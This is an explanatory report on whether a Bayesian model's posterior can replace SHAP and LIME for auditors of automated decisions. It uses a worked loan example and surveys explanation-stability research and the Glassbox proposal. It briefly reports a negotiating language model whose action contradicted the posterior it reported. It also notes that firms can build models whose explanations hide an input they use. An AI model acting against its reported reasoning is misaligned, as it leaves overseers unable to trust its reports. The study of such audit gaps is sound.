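# Can a Bayesian posterior replace post-hoc explanation for auditors of automated decisions?

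## The claim, and a loan decision to test it on

A Bayesian model is a statistical model that represents uncertainty about its parameters with a probability distribution. An ordinary scoring model fits one number for the weight of a missed payment, whereas a Bayesian model assigns probabilities to a range of possible weights. The posterior is the distribution over those weights after it has been updated with the data.

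Banks, insurers, benefit agencies and hospitals use statistical models to make or prepare decisions about people. This report uses "auditor" for the internal auditors, model validators, supervisors and court experts who have a duty to examine such a system as a whole and not just one of its outcomes. When a model is too complicated to follow, the usual recourse is post-hoc explanation, in which a separate procedure accounts for the finished model's output. The two best-known procedures are SHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the complex model's outputs near one case. Even *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025), which sides with such methods, describes them as approximations built from a black box's record of inputs and outputs. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) finds some irony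 in using a second complex system to remedy the first.

Others prefer models that need no second system to explain them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) traces the distinction to the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who in 2019 contrasted models whose structure people can read, such as a short decision tree or a sparse logistic regression, with black boxes that a second model explains afterwards. Rudin put the burden of proof on whoever wants the black box. Some advocates of Bayesian methods now make a bolder claim. In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) proposes routing high-stakes decisions through an explicit probabilistic model fixed in advance, and writes that this design "does not explain opacity, it replaces it". If that is right, an auditor can read the posterior instead of using SHAP or LIME. How much of it is right depends on what "the posterior"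 refers to and what the auditor needs to use it for, and both are easier to settle with a numerical example.

### A refused loan

A lender wants to predict whether an applicant will default. The lender and its figures are invented, but the type of model it uses is common. According to *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025), logistic regression and its relatives still dominate the modelling of default probabilities, mainly because people can interpret them.

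A logistic model does not add up probabilities, since a sum of probabilities could run past 1. It adds up log-odds. If p is the probability of default, the log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). A probability of 0.5 corresponds to log-odds of 0, a probability of 0.2 to −1.39 and a probability of 0.8 to +1.39. The lender's model has three inputs:

log-odds of default = a + b₁ × D + b₂ × (M − 0.5) + b₃ × (H − 1.0)

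D is the applicant's debt-to-income ratio in standard units, so that 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. M is the number of missed payments, and H is the length of the credit history in decades. The subtractions set the comparison point at an average debt-to-income ratio, half a missed payment (also an average) and ten years of history. At that point the three input terms are zero, leaving only the intercept, a.

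Before looking at any past loans, the lender chooses a probability distribution, the prior, for a, b₁, b₂ and b₃. The likelihood is the probability of the observed defaults and repayments for given values of these parameters. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the product so that the probabilities sum to 1, which gives the posterior.

One past borrower shows the mechanism. Suppose that b₂ can only be 0.4 or 0.8, each with prior probability 0.5, and that a is fixed at −2.0. The borrower had two missed payments, was at the comparison point in all other respects, and defaulted. With b₂ = 0.8, the log-odds of default were −2.0 + 0.8 × 1.5 = −0.8, a probability of 0.31. With b₂ = 0.4, they were −1.4, a probability of 0.20. The default was therefore about 1.6 times as probable under the larger weight, so the probability that b₂ = 0.8 rises from 0.50 to 0.61. If the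 borrower had repaid, it would have fallen to 0.46.

A real model does this for all parameters at once, over a continuum of values and with many borrowers. Guan and Jiao (2025), in *Efficient Mirror-type Kernels for the Metropolis-Hastings Algorithm*, write out such a model for a public dataset of 1,000 German credit customers. It has 24 predictors and an intercept, each with a normal prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 10, so the posterior is a distribution in 25 dimensions. The posterior has no convenient closed form, so an algorithm has to draw a long list of parameter values from it (ten million in their main runs). People usually look at a summary of this list. *Bayesian Regression for Predicting Subscription to Bank Term Deposits* (2024) prints a typical summary for a bank's marketing data, with −0.44 for the input labelled "default", 0.19 for "marital", and so on, each with a credible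 interval. A credible interval is a range that contains the quantity with a stated posterior probability, commonly 95%.

The invented lender's summary has only four lines. To keep the arithmetic short, this example assumes the four parameters are independent and normally distributed in the posterior. In practice they tend to be correlated, partly because people with heavy debts also miss payments. The applicant has a debt-to-income value of 1.5, two missed payments and a credit history of 0.4 decades, or four years. These values differ from the comparison point by 1.5, 1.5 and −0.6. Multiplying each difference by its coefficient gives that input's contribution, the amount it adds to the applicant's log-odds relative to the comparison point.

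| Term | Posterior mean (standard deviation) | Applicant's distance from comparison point | Added to log-odds | 95% credible interval of that amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −2.0 (0.10) | none | −2.00 | −2.20 to −1.80 |
| Debt-to-income | 0.60 (0.10) | 1.5 | +0.90 | 0.61 to 1.19 |
| Missed payments | 0.80 (0.15) | 1.5 | +1.20 | 0.76 to 1.64 |
| Credit history | −0.50 (0.20) | −0.6 | +0.30 | 0.06 to 0.54 |

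The short credit history counts against the applicant because longer histories lower the risk, which makes the coefficient negative, and this history is shorter than the comparison, which makes the difference negative too. Their product is therefore positive. The log-odds are −2.0 + 0.90 + 1.20 + 0.30 = 0.40, which converts to a probability of 1/(1 + e^−0.40), or about 0.60. The same formula gives 0.12 at the comparison point.

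Multiplying each standard deviation by the applicant's distance and squaring the result gives a variance. For independent parameters, these variances add: 0.0100 for the intercept, 0.0225 for debt, 0.0506 for missed payments and 0.0144 for credit history. The total is 0.0975, so the standard deviation of the log-odds is 0.31. A 95% interval for the log-odds is then 0.40 ± 1.96 × 0.31, or −0.21 to 1.01, which corresponds to probabilities of about 0.45 to 0.73. The coefficient for missed payments accounts for slightly more than half of the variance.

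Strictly, the lender acts on the predictive probability, which is the probability of default averaged over the whole posterior. Calculating the probability at the posterior means gives a different result because the conversion from log-odds to probability is nonlinear, but the difference here is only about 0.002, so the figure of 0.60 stands.

The lender refuses anyone whose predictive probability of default is above 0.20, a cut-off that should reflect what a default costs it compared with a lost customer. This applicant's probability is 0.60, so the lender refuses the loan. On the log-odds scale the cut-off is −1.39, nearly six standard deviations below the applicant's 0.40, so the lender's uncertainty about its coefficients makes no practical difference to the decision. The lender still can't be sure this person would default. The interval from 0.45 to 0.73 is a range for the probability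 of default, and even at its upper end more than one in four such applicants would repay.

### Three distributions with one name

*Transfer Learning Using Logistic Regression in Credit Scoring* (Beninel, Bouaguel and Belmufti, 2012) had already used the same German data as Guan and Jiao, with the same kind of logistic equation. Its "posteriori probability" is the probability that an individual falls into one of the two risk classes given that individual's characteristics, a single number that the paper compares with a fixed threshold. Guan and Jiao's posterior is instead a distribution over 25 coefficients, so an auditor who asked each team for "the posterior" would receive two different things.

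Another usage, common in monitoring and diagnosis, places the posterior over hypotheses about a particular case. Quirini (2026), in *An Information-Geometric Framework for Bayesian Credit Risk Monitoring*, models a bank's knowledge of one borrower as a distribution over two hidden traits, creditworthiness and financial fragility. The prior comes from what the bank knew when it granted the loan. Each month's monitoring scores update it, and the resulting posterior becomes the next month's prior. Quirini, who works on credit at Banca Monte dei Paschi di Siena, holds that credit risk described this way is the bank's state of knowledge, not an objective property of the borrower.

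Leonelli's worked example also belongs mostly to this type. A language model reads a hypothetical benefit claimant's file, and a Bayesian network (a diagram of variables with the probabilities that link them) turns the extracted facts into probabilities: 0.91 for unemployment, 0.97 for residency, 0.88 for the contribution record and 0.83 for having no income. The last line, 0.87 for eligibility, is a probability of the outcome, so two senses of the word can appear in one table. The parameter sense and the case sense can also appear in one model. *The determinants of bank loan recovery rates in good times and bad* (2018) describes the result of Bayesian inference as a joint distribution over all unknowns, which in its model are the parameters and the hidden variables for each loan.

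In the loan example, the posterior is the distribution over a, b₁, b₂ and b₃, and the 0.60 is a predictive probability. The model has no hidden traits, so it has no posterior over hypotheses about the applicant. This distinction matters a good deal for an audit because an auditor with the distribution over parameters can score any applicant, real or made up, and see how the lender would treat someone with one fewer missed payment. With only a distribution over one borrower's hidden state, the auditor could answer questions about that borrower alone. With only the 0.60, the auditor could answer almost none, because countless combinations of debt, missed payments and history produce that number.

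### The claim as four premises

What counts as a replacement depends on what the explanation is for. An auditor has to establish how the system works across all cases and whether its individual decisions can be reconstructed, while the person refused wants to know what counted against them and what they could change. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, makes a similar distinction. It says that explanations of a model's overall behaviour mainly concern developers, validators and regulators, while explanations of a single output mainly concern customers. However, *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026), which studies a system that blocks suspect transactions, describes compliance officers and regulators also asking for the reasoning behind any individual decision after the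 fact. Customers, meanwhile, may not find a list of contributions helpful. *From Explaining to Enabling* (2026), on insurance pricing, observes that SHAP and LIME both describe a single case but do not tell a policyholder what to change.

It is the auditor's job that the posterior is supposed to do. For it to do that job alone, the following would all have to be true:

1. The posterior produced the decision.
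2. An auditor can read it.
3. It is complete, in that it contains everything the auditor needs to know about the decision.
4. An outsider can check it.

Advocates rarely state these four separately, and they are easy to conflate because all four can look true in a small example. But they are independent, and a posterior can fully replace post-hoc explanation only if all four are true.

Suppose the lender also keeps a blacklist of addresses, and the applicant's address was on it. The posterior is still 0.60 and the arithmetic is still correct, but the blacklist would have stopped the loan at any score. Martens and colleagues note that deployed systems usually wrap such business rules around their models. *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* (2026) provides a purer example, using a language model trained to report a posterior as it bargained. At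 one turn of one dialogue, the model's leading hypothesis was correct and a planner using its reported posterior would have accepted the offer, but the model rejected it. An auditor who had only the posterior would have reconstructed the wrong decision.

Reading the posterior takes background knowledge even in the loan example, where readability looks like the safest premise because the whole posterior fits into four means and four standard deviations. The reader has to know that 0.80 per missed payment is measured in log-odds, and that the contribution of 1.20 depends on a comparison point somebody chose. The German credit model is small, and it already has 25 parameters.

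Completeness is a much stronger demand. The distribution over a, b₁, b₂ and b₃ does not include the figure 0.20. If the lender moved its cut-off to 0.65, the same posterior would lead to the same 0.60 and the applicant would get the loan. The posterior also does not record whether the lender chose sensible inputs. Leonelli acknowledges the corresponding weakness in the benefits design. A network that experts have set up wrongly will produce traces that are internally coherent but normatively wrong, and people may trust them more than they should because they look orderly. Leonelli presents the framework as a research programme with several unsolved problems and does not claim to have built it.

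An auditor can check the step from the posterior to the refusal with a pocket calculator. *Verifiable abstention makes AI leak diagnosis accountable in urban water distribution networks* (2026) gives an example of this in a working design. The system stores its posterior over possible leaks and a log of each computation, so an auditor can re-derive the decision "from the numbers alone". Checking the step from the loan records to the posterior is much harder. An outsider who wants to check whether the coefficient for missed payments has a mean of 0.80 needs the lender's data, prior and code, none of which are in a summary table.

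### Two weaker claims

Even if the posterior can't fully replace post-hoc explanation, it could still make SHAP and LIME redundant for feature attribution, which divides a score among its inputs. The loan example supports this narrower claim, because three multiplications gave the contributions of 0.90, 1.20 and 0.30, and a separate procedure could at best have recovered the same numbers.

But little of the benefit comes from the posterior. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, used a non-Bayesian model called an "explainable boosting machine", which adds up separate learned curves for its inputs and for some pairs of inputs. Because that structure yields exact importances, they could check SHAP and LIME against them. The readable structure also reduced accuracy very little. Trained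 on a US health survey with 442,067 respondents, the model scored 0.843 on a standard measure of how well a model ranks people by risk (1 is perfect), and the best of nine alternatives scored 0.844.

An auditor can read the contributions directly because the model is additive. A conventional logistic regression with the same four coefficients would give the same 0.90, 1.20 and 0.30, whereas a Bayesian neural network has a posterior over thousands of weights and no such list. The posterior adds the intervals, which are useful because the 0.30 for credit history could plausibly be as low as 0.06, and an auditor should know that before treating it as a reason for the refusal. But the claim about attribution holds for additive models, Bayesian or not, and requires only that the model produced the decision and that an auditor can read the model.

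The most modest version makes the posterior one document in a larger audit file. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (2026), which concerns the policing of AI-written text in academic publishing, proposes roughly this: a report that states the prior assumptions, the evidence used, the evidence missing, and the posterior probability that somebody broke the rules. For the refused loan, the file would hold the four-line summary, the prior, a description of the past loans, the cut-off and the reasons for it, and a log showing that the score of 0.60 triggered the refusal. This version is hard to object to because it only requires the posterior to be useful. But it doesn't call for removing SHAP and LIME from the file, so it gives up the reduction in work that made the original claim attractive.

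## What SHAP and LIME tell an auditor

For the refused loan, SHAP gives contributions of 0.90, 1.20 and 0.30, the same values the lender can already calculate from its coefficients. Working through SHAP and LIME by hand shows why they match, and how a small change can make a post-hoc explanation differ from the coefficients.

### Dividing a score among its inputs

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a payoff among players who had earned it together. The players join one at a time, each gets credit for the rise in the total on joining, and the rule averages these credits over every possible order of joining. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied the rule to models, with the inputs as players and the model's output as the payoff. In a model with d inputs, the SHAP value of input i is

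φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and |S| is the number of inputs in the set. The term v(S) is the model's average output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have values drawn from data on other people, called the "background data". The fraction with factorials is the share of all possible orders of adding the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. With three inputs, it is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each set containing one other input and 1/3 for the set containing both.

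Three inputs have only eight subsets, so an auditor can do the whole calculation for the refused applicant. In this example, the background data consist of one reference person whose inputs exactly match the comparison point.

| Inputs with the applicant's values | Log-odds of default | Probability of default |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2.00 | 0.12 |
| Debt-to-income | −1.10 | 0.25 |
| Missed payments | −0.80 | 0.31 |
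| Credit history | −1.70 | 0.15 |
| Debt-to-income, missed payments | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| Debt-to-income, credit history | −0.80 | 0.31 |
| Missed payments, credit history | −0.50 | 0.38 |
| All three | 0.40 | 0.60 |

On the log-odds scale, adding the missed payments raises the score by 1.20 from any starting row, for example from −2.00 to −0.80 or from −1.10 to 0.10. The SHAP value is the average of the four identical increments, so it is also 1.20. The same calculation gives 0.90 and 0.30 for the other two inputs. Lundberg and Lee show that, for a linear model with independent inputs, the SHAP value is the coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. The SHAP values therefore match the loan example only if the averages in the background data equal the lender's comparison point.

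The calculation used the posterior means of the coefficients. Repeating it for each posterior draw would also reproduce the credible intervals, so for this model SHAP is a slower way to get a table the lender already has. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP, wrote that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself".

### Where the match breaks down

The last column of the table shows the first departure. On the probability scale, missed payments add 0.19 when added first (from 0.12 to 0.31) and 0.29 when added last (from 0.31 to 0.60), because the logistic curve is steeper in the middle than near the ends. Averaging over all orders gives SHAP values of 0.18 for debt, 0.24 for missed payments and 0.06 for credit history. They add up to the rise from 0.12 to 0.60, and the ranking of the inputs stays the same. But no fixed factor converts the log-odds contribution of missed payments,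 1.20, into 0.24, because the 0.24 also depends on the applicant's debt and credit history. An auditor who compares a SHAP report in probabilities with a list of contributions in log-odds will find that the numbers differ even if both are correct.

Interactions between inputs also make SHAP values harder to interpret. Suppose the lender adds a term for people with both heavy debts and missed payments, and it raises this applicant's log-odds by 0.45. The term is zero unless both inputs differ from the comparison point, so whichever input is added second gets the full 0.45. SHAP averages over the two orders and gives each input half, which makes the debt contribution 1.125 and the missed-payment contribution 1.425. An auditor who sees only these totals can't tell that 0.225 of each would disappear if the other input were at the comparison point.

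When inputs are correlated, SHAP's attributions depend on how it fills in absent inputs. The marginal version, also called interventional, uses values from the background data regardless of the applicant's other characteristics. The conditional version uses values typical of people who share the characteristics already in the set. The two agree only if the inputs are independent, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. For the lender's linear model, the marginal version returns 0.90, 1.20 and 0.30 even when the inputs are correlated, but the conditional version does not. Suppose the lender's file also records overdraft fees, which the model ignores, and that people with this applicant's fees have on average 0.75 more missed payments than other people. Knowing only the fees then raises the expected log-odds by 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60. Once the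 missed payments are known, the fees add nothing. Conditional SHAP averages the two cases, so it assigns 0.30 to the fees, as much as to the credit history, and reduces the share of the missed payments from 1.20 to 0.90.

A contribution of 0.30 from an input with a coefficient of zero is wrong for an auditor who wants to know what the model used, but it may be a useful lead for one looking for a proxy. Lundberg and Lee's original definition was conditional. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) describes how the marginal version became dominant, partly because it corresponds to setting an input by intervention. The most common software packages now use the marginal version.

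The marginal version also has a drawback: it mixes one person's values with another's, which can produce unrealistic borrowers, such as a twenty-year-old with thirty years of credit history. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) reduces this problem by swapping whole blocks of related fields, but it does not check whether combinations of different blocks are plausible. The choice of blocks also affects the result, because a block's Shapley value does not generally equal the sum of its fields' Shapley values. An auditor therefore cannot add up the entries in a standard field-by-field report to find how much "payment history" counted.

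### A straight line near one applicant

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define LIME's explanation of a case x as the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L = Σ πₓ(z) [f(z) − g(z′)]²

Here f is the model under examination, z is an altered copy of the case x, and z′ is a simplified description of that copy, such as a list of which words of a text are still present. The weight πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) falls as the distance D between the copy and the original grows, and σ sets how quickly. The term Ω(g) penalises complex explanations, in practice by limiting the number of inputs they use.

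LIME generates a few thousand altered copies of the case, runs the model on each, and weights the results by how close each copy is to the original. It then selects a small number of inputs and fits a linear regression to the model's outputs. The coefficients of that regression are the explanation.

LIME would recover the coefficients 0.60, 0.80 and −0.50 if it were applied to the log-odds of the refused loan, with numerical changes to the inputs and no penalty, because the points it fits would already lie on a plane. These are slopes per unit, so the auditor must multiply them by the applicant's distances to get contributions. But the original method fits probabilities. Very close to this applicant, the slope of the probability is the coefficient times 0.60 × 0.40, which gives about 0.14, 0.19 and −0.12. A larger σ changes these numbers because the line then has to fit more distant parts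 of the curve. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), log-odds suit a linear model better, but the coefficients then describe something further removed from the probability on which the decision is based.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if a model is strongly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggested measuring how well the line fits the model's outputs on the altered copies and reporting the result with the explanation.

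### Background data, sampling noise and faithfulness

An auditor uses an explanation as evidence, so it matters whether someone else would have produced the same one. Suppose the lender's explanation team draws background data from people with an average credit history of eight years instead of ten. The SHAP value for credit history falls from 0.30 to 0.20 and the starting point rises from −2.00 to −1.90, even though the applicant and the model are the same. *VARSHAP* (2025) reports a larger effect in an experiment with two artificial datasets that differed only in a region far from the point being explained. One input's SHAP value at that point went from positive to negative. LIME's results changed less, as expected from a method that gives distant points little weight. Changing the background data changes the quantity that SHAP calculates, so more computing power does not remove the discrepancy.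 A later section covers how a lender should choose the background data.

Sampling noise is a separate problem. The number of sets doubles with each additional input, so the 24 predictors of the German credit model form almost 17 million. KernelSHAP, the general-purpose version, therefore runs the model on a sample of sets and uses a weighted regression to estimate all the SHAP values at once. It usually samples the background data too. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much the results vary between runs. They trained several types of model on four datasets and explained each prediction five times, each time with a new sample of 100 background records. With a neural network trained on Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, the most important input differed in 42.9% of the pairs of runs. On the smaller German credit and diabetes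 datasets, the most important input stayed the same in about 96% to 97% of runs.

Even on the German data, however, Hwang and colleagues show an applicant whom the model confidently classed as a bad risk. Two runs of the explanation gave this applicant entirely different top three inputs. One listed the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration, and the other listed savings, the state of the current account and credit history. If a bank filed only one of these runs, its auditor could not know that the other existed.

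Larger samples help but take more computing time. Explaining 9,000 borrowers once took about a day on a single high-end graphics processor, and five runs took about five days. Hwang and colleagues also tried summarising the background data by a few cluster centres. Repeated runs then agreed much better, but they explained decisions relative to the summary rather than the full background data. On Give Me Some Credit, between 78% and 90% of these explanations differed from a full-background reference in their top three inputs by more than the study's threshold.

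Retraining a model can also change its SHAP rankings. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 gradient-boosted tree models on the same 30,000 Taiwanese credit card accounts, changing only the random seed. The models predicted default about equally well. The strongest and weakest variables kept their ranks across the models, but the ranks of those in the middle varied. Stability also depends on the type of model. Uddin and Aziz (2026), in *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection*, scored the agreement between SHAP rankings over 30 resamples on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.99 for boosted trees and 0.50 for a recurrent neural network. One reason for the gap is that SHAP has an exact algorithm for tree models but generally requires approximations for networks. An auditor can't assume that SHAP rankings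 will be stable for one model because they were stable for another.

A perfectly stable explanation may still be unfaithful, meaning it does not describe the computation that produced the output. SHAP values always add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score, so a correct total is no evidence of faithfulness. In the interaction example above, the total is correct but the explanation conceals the interaction. A common alternative is to neutralise the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measure how far the prediction moves, but this test can also fail. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, applied such a test to an overconfident model of malnutrition in Madagascar. The test score was 0.620 whether they neutralised three inputs or 82 of the 83, so it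 could not distinguish a good ranking from a bad one. Their dataset had only 253 records, and the result is best taken as a warning about the test.

These problems arise without any bad faith. A firm can also deliberately build a model whose post-hoc explanations hide an input that it uses.

### What one explanation rules out

Suppose an auditor receives one applicant's score and SHAP values. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) proves a theorem about how much the auditor has learned about how everyone else is treated.

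They begin with the set of all decision functions that the auditor considers possible, such as all linear models or all decision trees. The score narrows this set to the functions that would give this applicant this score, F_predict. The explanation narrows it further to those that would also produce the same explanation, F_explain. For a random sample S of other people, each set of functions allows certain patterns of predictions. The explanation is informative if

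Pr( F_explain on S is strictly smaller than F_predict on S ) > 0

When a group of people is drawn at random, there must be some chance that the explanation rules out a pattern of predictions that the score alone allows.

An auditor can recover the lender's whole linear model from a single applicant's explanation. Dividing the contribution of 1.20 by the distance of 1.5 gives the coefficient 0.80, and the same division gives 0.60 for debt and −0.50 for credit history. Subtracting the contributions from the total of 0.40 leaves the intercept. The auditor can then calculate every other applicant's score, provided that none of the distances is zero and the auditor knows the background averages.

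Günther and colleagues prove that if an auditor knows only that a model is a decision tree of some depth, no finite number of SHAP explanations can rule out any treatment of a thousand other applicants. The (marginal) SHAP values of a case depend only on the model's average output and on its output for people who share at least one exact input value with that case. A sufficiently deep tree can therefore put each of the thousand in a tiny compartment of their own and treat them in any way without changing the SHAP values of the explained cases. The result also covers additive models whose components are trees of unlimited depth. SHAP recovers each component's contribution exactly in these models, but the contribution at one debt level doesn't determine the contribution at the next.

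SHAP becomes informative once the trees have a maximum depth, but only in the weak sense that it excludes at least one pattern of predictions. The proof also needs a sample of roughly 2 to the power of the maximum depth. An ordinary boosted model of 200 trees with six levels each is equivalent to one tree of up to 1,200 levels, so the proof could require roughly 2¹²⁰⁰ applicants, far more than any lender has. The negative result concerns only what an auditor can deduce with certainty. It does not show that SHAP is misleading about the models that firms typically train.

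The theorem supports the view that local explanations work best where they are least necessary. It does not particularly favor Bayesian models, because an explanation's usefulness depends on the simplicity of the function and the auditor's knowledge of it. Günther and colleagues suggest supplying further facts with the explanation, such as a guaranteed limit on how fast the score can change from one applicant to a similar one.

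### The case for keeping them

An auditor rarely chooses the model. A bank may use boosted trees for fraud, a neural network for documents and a purchased score that it can only query, and none of these has a posterior to read. SHAP and LIME require only the ability to run the model on new inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues made this a design requirement for LIME, arguing that it would let the same tool explain future models. An auditor can also use the same procedure to compare competing models.

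Imperfect explanations can still uncover serious faults. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it classified 94% of unseen messages correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The accuracy figure did not reveal this problem. An explanation used to find such faults does not have to be exact, because the auditor then checks any suspicion against the data.

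The long-standing and fair complaint that these methods lack error margins is also becoming weaker. Auditors often summarise an input's importance by its average absolute SHAP value across a population. Whitehouse and colleagues provide confidence intervals for this average and for the average of the squared values. Putting a fitted model straight into the formula carries the model's errors into the estimate, so they add correction terms that cancel the largest part of those errors. They also replace the absolute value, which has a sharp corner at zero, with a smooth curve that approaches it as the amount of data grows.

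The intervals, however, describe the true relationship between inputs and outcomes in the population. For the lender, they would show how strongly debt predicts default among borrowers, and they would be the same even if the lender's model ignored debt. An auditor could use them to ask whether the model has missed something important, but not to establish why it refused an applicant.

### Posteriors over explanations

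Bayesian statistics can also enter through the explanation itself. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) had drawn attention to the uncertainty that LIME's random sampling introduces. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, responded with BayesLIME and BayesSHAP. Both treat the explanation as a small Bayesian regression:

y = φᵀz + ε, with ε ~ N(0, σ²/πₓ(z))

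Here y is the black box's output for the altered case z, φ holds the explanation's weights, and ε is the gap between the linear explanation and the black box. The weights and σ² have priors, and the outputs for the altered cases are the data. If the altered cases are weighted the same way, the posterior mean of φ equals the ordinary LIME or KernelSHAP result, so the Bayesian version adds a credible interval for each weight and an estimate of the misfit.

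For one defendant in COMPAS, a criminal-justice dataset, LIME ranked the inputs differently with 100 altered cases than with 2,000. The BayesLIME intervals overlapped in the smaller run, a sign that the ranking was not settled, and separated in the larger one. Slack and colleagues also derive a formula for how many more altered cases a user needs to reach a chosen precision. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many cases.

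The BayesSHAP posterior differs from the lender's. In the loan example, the contribution of the missed payments has a 95% interval from 0.76 to 1.64 because past loans leave the coefficient uncertain, and only more loan data would narrow it. BayesSHAP holds the model fixed. If the model's coefficient were 0.80, the BayesSHAP interval would narrow around 1.20 as the number of queries grew, even if the lender had estimated that coefficient from only fifty loans. An auditor could easily mistake a narrow BayesSHAP interval for evidence that the lender had enough loan data, when it shows only that somebody queried the model enough times to estimate the contribution precisely.

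*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) audited models that read a short text and return a probability for each of several options. It tested whether a Bayesian treatment makes explanations better at a task with a known answer, revealing redundant evidence, where either of two words is enough to support the decision. Deleting one word at a time misses such cases because the other word preserves the decision. In one example, a request for calendar notifications, the model gave its choice a probability of 99.99%, and no single deletion changed that choice.

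To know the correct answers in advance, Brom and Weigang planted invented words in the training data, including two that each signalled the same request. They then ran the trained model on every combination of words or short phrases in a test message and rounded the probabilities to two decimals, as a commercial system in the study does. They used several methods to label the evidence as unique, redundant, effective only in combination, or none of these. They scored each method by F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect result. The Bayesian method, which fitted a regression with terms for single words and pairs and treated each rounded probability as an interval, scored 0.300. The Shapley interaction index, which averages how far the joint effect of two words departs from the sum of their separate effects, scored 0.901. HEDGE, which builds explanations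 hierarchically, scored 0.889.

The comparison covered only ways of explaining a single non-Bayesian model, so it does not show what an auditor could learn from a Bayesian model's posterior. Brom and Weigang suspect that rounding left the pair terms so uncertain that every credible interval included zero, but they did not test this. The planted test also worked only for redundant evidence, because the model had not learned the other two patterns in the expected form.

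The same audit found that error margins on explanations were unreliable when the system rounded its probabilities. With rounded probabilities, the 90% intervals of the Bayesian regression contained the true Shapley value of a word in only 64% to 72% of cases, and those of BayesSHAP in about a third or fewer. The intervals from a version of KernelSHAP contained the true value in about 90% of cases with unrounded outputs and 59% to 63% with rounded ones. When the system returns 1.00 for most versions of a text, an auditor can tell that its certainty is above some level, but not how far above. For short texts, an auditor with access to unrounded outputs can avoid the problem by calculating the exact Shapley values, which took a median of 64 runs of the model.

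### What analysts did with the explanations

Only testing can show whether these explanations improve decisions, but most evaluations of SHAP have relied on numerical measures of explanation quality. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of the Shapley method, which differed in how they represent an absent input. The 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. In each review, they saw the model's score with one of the eight explanations or with none, decided whether the case was risky, and rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation. The screen layout stayed the same throughout.

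No version made the analysts reliably more accurate, but several made them more confident. With conditional explanations, the odds of a higher confidence rating were 1.58 times those with no explanation, while the odds of a correct decision were practically the same (0.99 times). Analysts found explanations clearest when the method drew each absent input separately from the data. They found a baseline of zeros confusing, although it scored best on one of the standard tests of faithfulness. None of the numerical measures, including sparsity and faithfulness, was positively associated with clarity or confidence.

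Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk that explanations encourage people to rely on a model without helping them notice its errors. The analysts judged individual cases under operational conditions, whereas an auditor can run further tests, so the result only partly applies to auditors. One of the two models behind the scores was a logistic regression, as in the loan example. The explanations appeared as bar charts without credible intervals, so it is unclear whether showing the uncertainty in each contribution would have reduced the analysts' confidence.

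## Is the posterior what produced the decision?

SHAP and LIME are separate from the model they explain, so an auditor who uses them has to check how well the explanation matches the model. Advocates of reading the posterior want to remove the need for that check. In the loan example, an auditor who recalculates the 0.60 and compares it with the cut-off repeats the lender's own computation. Leonelli bases a design on this idea, in which the structure that produces the output and the structure open to inspection are "the same object".

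The argument is sound if the software really uses the posterior to reach its decisions. This has to be established for each system, and the presence of a posterior in a document does not establish it.

### The Glassbox proposal

Leonelli's Glassbox Framework, from June 2026, is for offices that use a language model to read documents. Leonelli agrees with Rudin's criticism of post-hoc methods but thinks Rudin's advice to use an interpretable model instead no longer fits these offices, because a decision tree cannot read a claimant's letters. The framework therefore uses the language model to read the documents and a Bayesian network for the reasoning.

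Leonelli criticizes post-hoc methods on three grounds. They are unstable, since two nearly identical inputs with the same prediction can get very different explanations. They give people nothing to contest, because anyone who disputes a SHAP value is disputing an approximation made by another system. They also leave an accountability gap, because a list of influential inputs does not show whether the decision was consistent with the law or with expert knowledge.

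These charges differ in strength. Leonelli calls instability a structural consequence of approximating a complex function with a simpler one, but SHAP reproduces the loan model's contributions exactly, and much of the measured instability comes from sampling. The accountability gap is real but not unique to SHAP, since the lender's four coefficients don't show whether a lender may legally count credit history either. The charge about contestation is the most persuasive, at least for black boxes. Glassbox can also be unstable, because if the language model extracts different facts from two similar files, the network will treat the two claimants differently, however stable its arithmetic is.

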